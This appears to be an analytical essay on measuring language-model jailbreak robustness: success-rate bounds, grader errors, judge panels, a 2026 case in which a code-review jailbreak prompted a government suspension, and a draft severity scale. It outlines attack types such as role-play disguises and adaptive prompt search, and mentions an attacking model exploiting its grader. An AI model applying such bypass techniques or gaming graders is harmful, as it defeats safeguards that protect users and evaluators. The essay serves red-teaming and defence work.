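Even a working attack that never succeeds leaves room for a substantial success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

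A run of 100 failed attacks puts the attack success rate below about 3%, and a run of 3,000 puts it below about 0.1%. A developer would need three million failures in a row to claim a rate below one in a million.

The bound offers limited reassurance because an attacker can also make many attempts. If the true success rate were at the upper limit, $n$ more attempts by the same attacker would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Zero successes in 3,000 attempts is therefore weak evidence that another 3,000 would all fail.

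The attempts also have to be independent. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts by rewording 50 ideas 20 times each, and all versions of an idea tend to fail together, they may provide only as much evidence as 50 independent attempts. The bound is then 6% instead of 0.3%.

$p$ depends on the attacker as much as on the guard. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Anthropic's Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises, such as codes and role-play, succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. An adaptive search, which developed several candidate prompts and kept the best, succeeded on 5.0% of the same requests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because each "attempt" by the search includes several rounds of prompts. But running more static attempts would not have revealed how often the adaptive search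 succeeds.

### Graders make mistakes

Suppose the language model that grades the attacks recognises a share $s$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures as successes. If the true success rate is $p$, the reported rate is

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

With the error rates of FAR.AI's graders ($s=0.76$ and $f=0.02$), a weak system with a true attack success rate of 50% would look stronger than it is, at 39%. A strong system with a true rate of 1% would look weaker than it is, at 2.7%, and nearly three quarters of the apparent successes against it would be grading mistakes.

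Automated search makes false successes more common because it tries many candidates and stops at the first one the grader accepts. One of Franco's attacks allowed up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams, or up to 96 tries per request. If all 96 tries fail, and the grader has an independent 2% chance of mistaking each failure for a success, there is an 86% chance that it accepts at least one.

An attacking model guided by the grader's score can learn to exploit the grader, as happened in one of Nasr and colleagues' runs. This is one reason to check by hand the attacks that the grader marks as successful.

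Franco graded replies in two stages to remove false successes. One model scored replies during the attack, then five judge models from five companies reread every reply it flagged. An attack counted as a success only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the judges confirmed between 15.5% and 59.9% of the flagged successes, depending on the attack. The attack with 96 tries per request had the lowest confirmation rate on both models, as the calculation above would suggest.

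Adding judges helps only if they are willing to disagree. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of what it saw. The five later judges also differed widely, from one that confirmed 20.0% of flagged replies to one that confirmed 66.5%. How many of them had to agree changed both the success rates and the ranking of the models:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
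|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least four | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 did best under every rule, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 did worst depended on the rule. This is a good reason to publish the individual verdicts or, as Franco did, the results under each rule.

The panel could not recover successes that the first model had missed, because it never received them. No one has checked the panel's verdicts against human judgment on a large scale. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. A grader that read only the opening would have recorded these as failed attacks.

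Empty replies also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 returned text in 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the adaptive search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack came mostly from declining to answer. Operators should still count that as protection, but they also need to know how often the model declines harmless requests, which a test of only harmful requests can't measure.

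### The jailbreak behind a recall

A success rate counts all bypasses equally, although one may give an attacker a working weapon and another only information available through any search engine. The problem with having no agreed way to distinguish them became clear in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

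Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June, when the government lifted the restrictions. The government had ordered them after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

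This makes it very likely that the jailbreak prompted the order, but the detailed public account comes from the company the order affected. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #76*, also describes Amazon's finding as the reported cause. It quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the government's work to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but this does not explain why the government had acted. Anthropic's view of the severity has some outside support. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. She judged that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

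Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This static result doesn't measure how the classifier would do against someone who adapted the technique to it. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless programming requests, but did not say how many more in its announcement.

The case also shows why a bypass rate should be reported with a description of what got through. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip past. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and says that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June worked only for requests within that margin. An attacker who gets a harmless answer that the guard was set to block has bypassed the guard but gained little.

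### A scale for severity

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
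- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if one output reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0. Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of the weaker models is right.

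A jailbreak's severity level also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This comparison measures what one jailbreak adds, which a developer needs to know to decide what to fix first. It is less suitable for judging total danger. If several companies' models could all help with the same attack, each company could say that its own jailbreak added nothing, even though attackers were better off than before any of the models existed. The fourth question has a similar weakness, because a technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero but would score much higher as soon as it leaked.

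Who scores a jailbreak's severity also matters. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies dispute the severity of jailbreaks, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave is describing the experience of FAR.AI, which he leads and which tests models for many of these companies before release. A common scale would make disputes over severity easier to follow, but the company would still have a reason to choose the lower score. The Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry rating system in November, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). It resembles the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities and considers capability gain, scope and ease of use.

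### What a safety argument can rest on

A developer may want to argue that a chatbot is safe to release because its guard will stop people seeking help with weapons. A good test can support the more limited claim that attackers with no more knowledge, feedback, skill and attempts than the testers will rarely succeed against this version of the system. The developer then has to argue separately that the attackers it worries about are no stronger than the testers.

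It is therefore best to test with a stronger attacker than the argument assumes. If experts who can see the guard's score fail after 10,000 attempts per request, a novice who sees only refusals and makes 100 attempts will probably fail too. But a guard that stops novices may still fail against experts, as Anthropic's classifiers did against UK AISI.

A robustness claim also goes out of date when the system or the available attacks change. In Franco's study, a single persuasive rewording, with no feedback or search, succeeded on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.6% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the change in the target may not explain the whole increase. The increase still matters to developers because attackers will have the newer model too.

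No test of this kind can support a claim that no universal jailbreak exists, and Anthropic did not make that claim for Fable 5. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours without finding one, but that it expected somebody eventually would. Its argument relied on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and on detecting successful attacks quickly. Partly for this purpose, it began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

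An argument like this needs evidence about detection as well as bypass rates. UK AISI's automated attack on the earlier classifiers ran from accounts that were exempt from bans, so it tested the classifiers without one of the main protections that normally back them up. A developer that wants to count bans and monitoring as protection could have testers repeat such an attack from ordinary accounts. It could then report how many accounts were banned, how far the testers got and how long it took to stop them.
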